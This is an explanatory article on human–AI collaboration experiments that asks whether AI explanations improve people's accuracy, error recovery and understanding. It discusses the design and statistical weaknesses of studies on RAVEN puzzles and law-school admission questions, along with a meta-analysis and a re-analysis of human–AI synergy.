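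This test needs a measure of how well people do without the AI, because explanations can change people's skill at the task. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which incorrect explanations left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. The paper also tests understanding directly, because explanations could affect joint accuracy by changing trust or reliance instead of comprehension.

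### A large difference based on four errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared several kinds of help on two tasks. One was solving RAVEN puzzles, in which a person sees eight pictures and chooses which of eight candidates completes the pattern, and the other was answering law-school admission questions. Each group had 20 students, who each worked on ten problems. Every group with AI help saw six right predictions and four wrong ones.

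The researchers measured *error recovery*, the share of wrong predictions for which a student rejected the AI's answer and chose the correct one.

| Task | Help in addition to the prediction | Right predictions accepted | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| RAVEN | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| Admission questions | None | 62.5% | 27.5% |
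| Admission questions | Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Admission questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Admission questions | Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the RAVEN puzzles, students who saw probabilities made 30 recoveries from errors out of a possible 80, compared with 13 out of 80 for those who read explanations (20 students per group, with four errors each). The revised paper scores each student once and compares all four groups, which gives *p* = .055, so it reports the difference as a description of this sample and doesn't claim that probabilities work better. A standard test that compared only these two groups and treated every judgement as independent would give a *p*-value of about 0.002, but this would be misleading because the two groups were the most extreme of the four and one student's four answers are not independent.

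The choice of puzzles adds uncertainty that the *p*-value doesn't cover. Cohen and colleagues selected ten puzzles separately for each condition, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models, so the comparison is between two different sets of four errors. If students recovered from 20% of the errors on three puzzles and 90% on an easy fourth, their average would be 37.5%. Recruiting more students wouldn't solve this. It would be better to draw each student's errors at random from a large pool and use the same pool for every kind of help.

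Error recovery also requires students to solve the puzzle, so a student who correctly rejected the AI's answer but then chose another wrong one counts as a failure. Students without AI solved only 24.6% of the RAVEN puzzles, so many who doubted a prediction must have had trouble finding the right answer among the other seven.

A smaller experiment showed 27 students the prediction first and the explanation afterwards, on the same puzzle, which avoided the problem of different errors. The analysis covered 206 trials on which a student's first answer had differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were right 33.67% of the time both before and after the explanation. Over the whole experiment, explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable effect of explanations on how students handled right and wrong predictions.

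On the admission questions, the language model's explanations seemed to have the opposite effect from the one they had on the puzzles. Students who saw the explanations accepted more of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from more of its errors than students who saw only the prediction. They were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

The gain in accuracy is convincing, but the gain in error recovery is less so. The paper reports the same test statistic for both, and one is probably a copying error. The recovery rates correspond to 38, 29, 28 and 22 successes out of 80, and a rough test that treats these as independent gives a *p*-value of about 0.07. The researchers also asked the language model to comment on all four answers to each question. If students saw all the comments, they had help with the question as well as a reason for the AI's choice.

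### What pooled results add

Combining many studies reduces the influence of any one set of errors. The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers 33 studies from 27 articles. People who saw predictions with explanations did better than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but that difference includes the benefit of the predictions themselves. They did better than people who saw predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). An effect of that size would put about 54% of people with explanations above the average for people without them, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

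Even this may overstate the advantage. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or excluding participants after the fact. The advantage was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

These figures combine accuracy on right and wrong predictions. An average near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that they followed more predictions of both kinds and the gains and losses cancelled out, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. Haag also left out studies that asked people to predict the model's output, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about what people understood. Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on features, examples and changes to the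 case. From Fok and Weld's argument, we would expect a difference between explanations that let people check the answer and those that don't, but Haag didn't group them that way.

Feedback may matter more than the type of explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. It defines *synergy* as how far a person and an AI together outperformed the better of the two alone. Explanations were associated with positive synergy in studies where people saw the correct answers, and with negative synergy in studies where they didn't. The proposed reason is that people can't learn which explanations accompany errors unless they find out when the model was wrong.

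The studies differed in many other ways, so the paper recommends experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn. Those experiments would also need a control group that sees the same correct answers without the AI, because seeing correct answers helps people learn about the task as well as the model.
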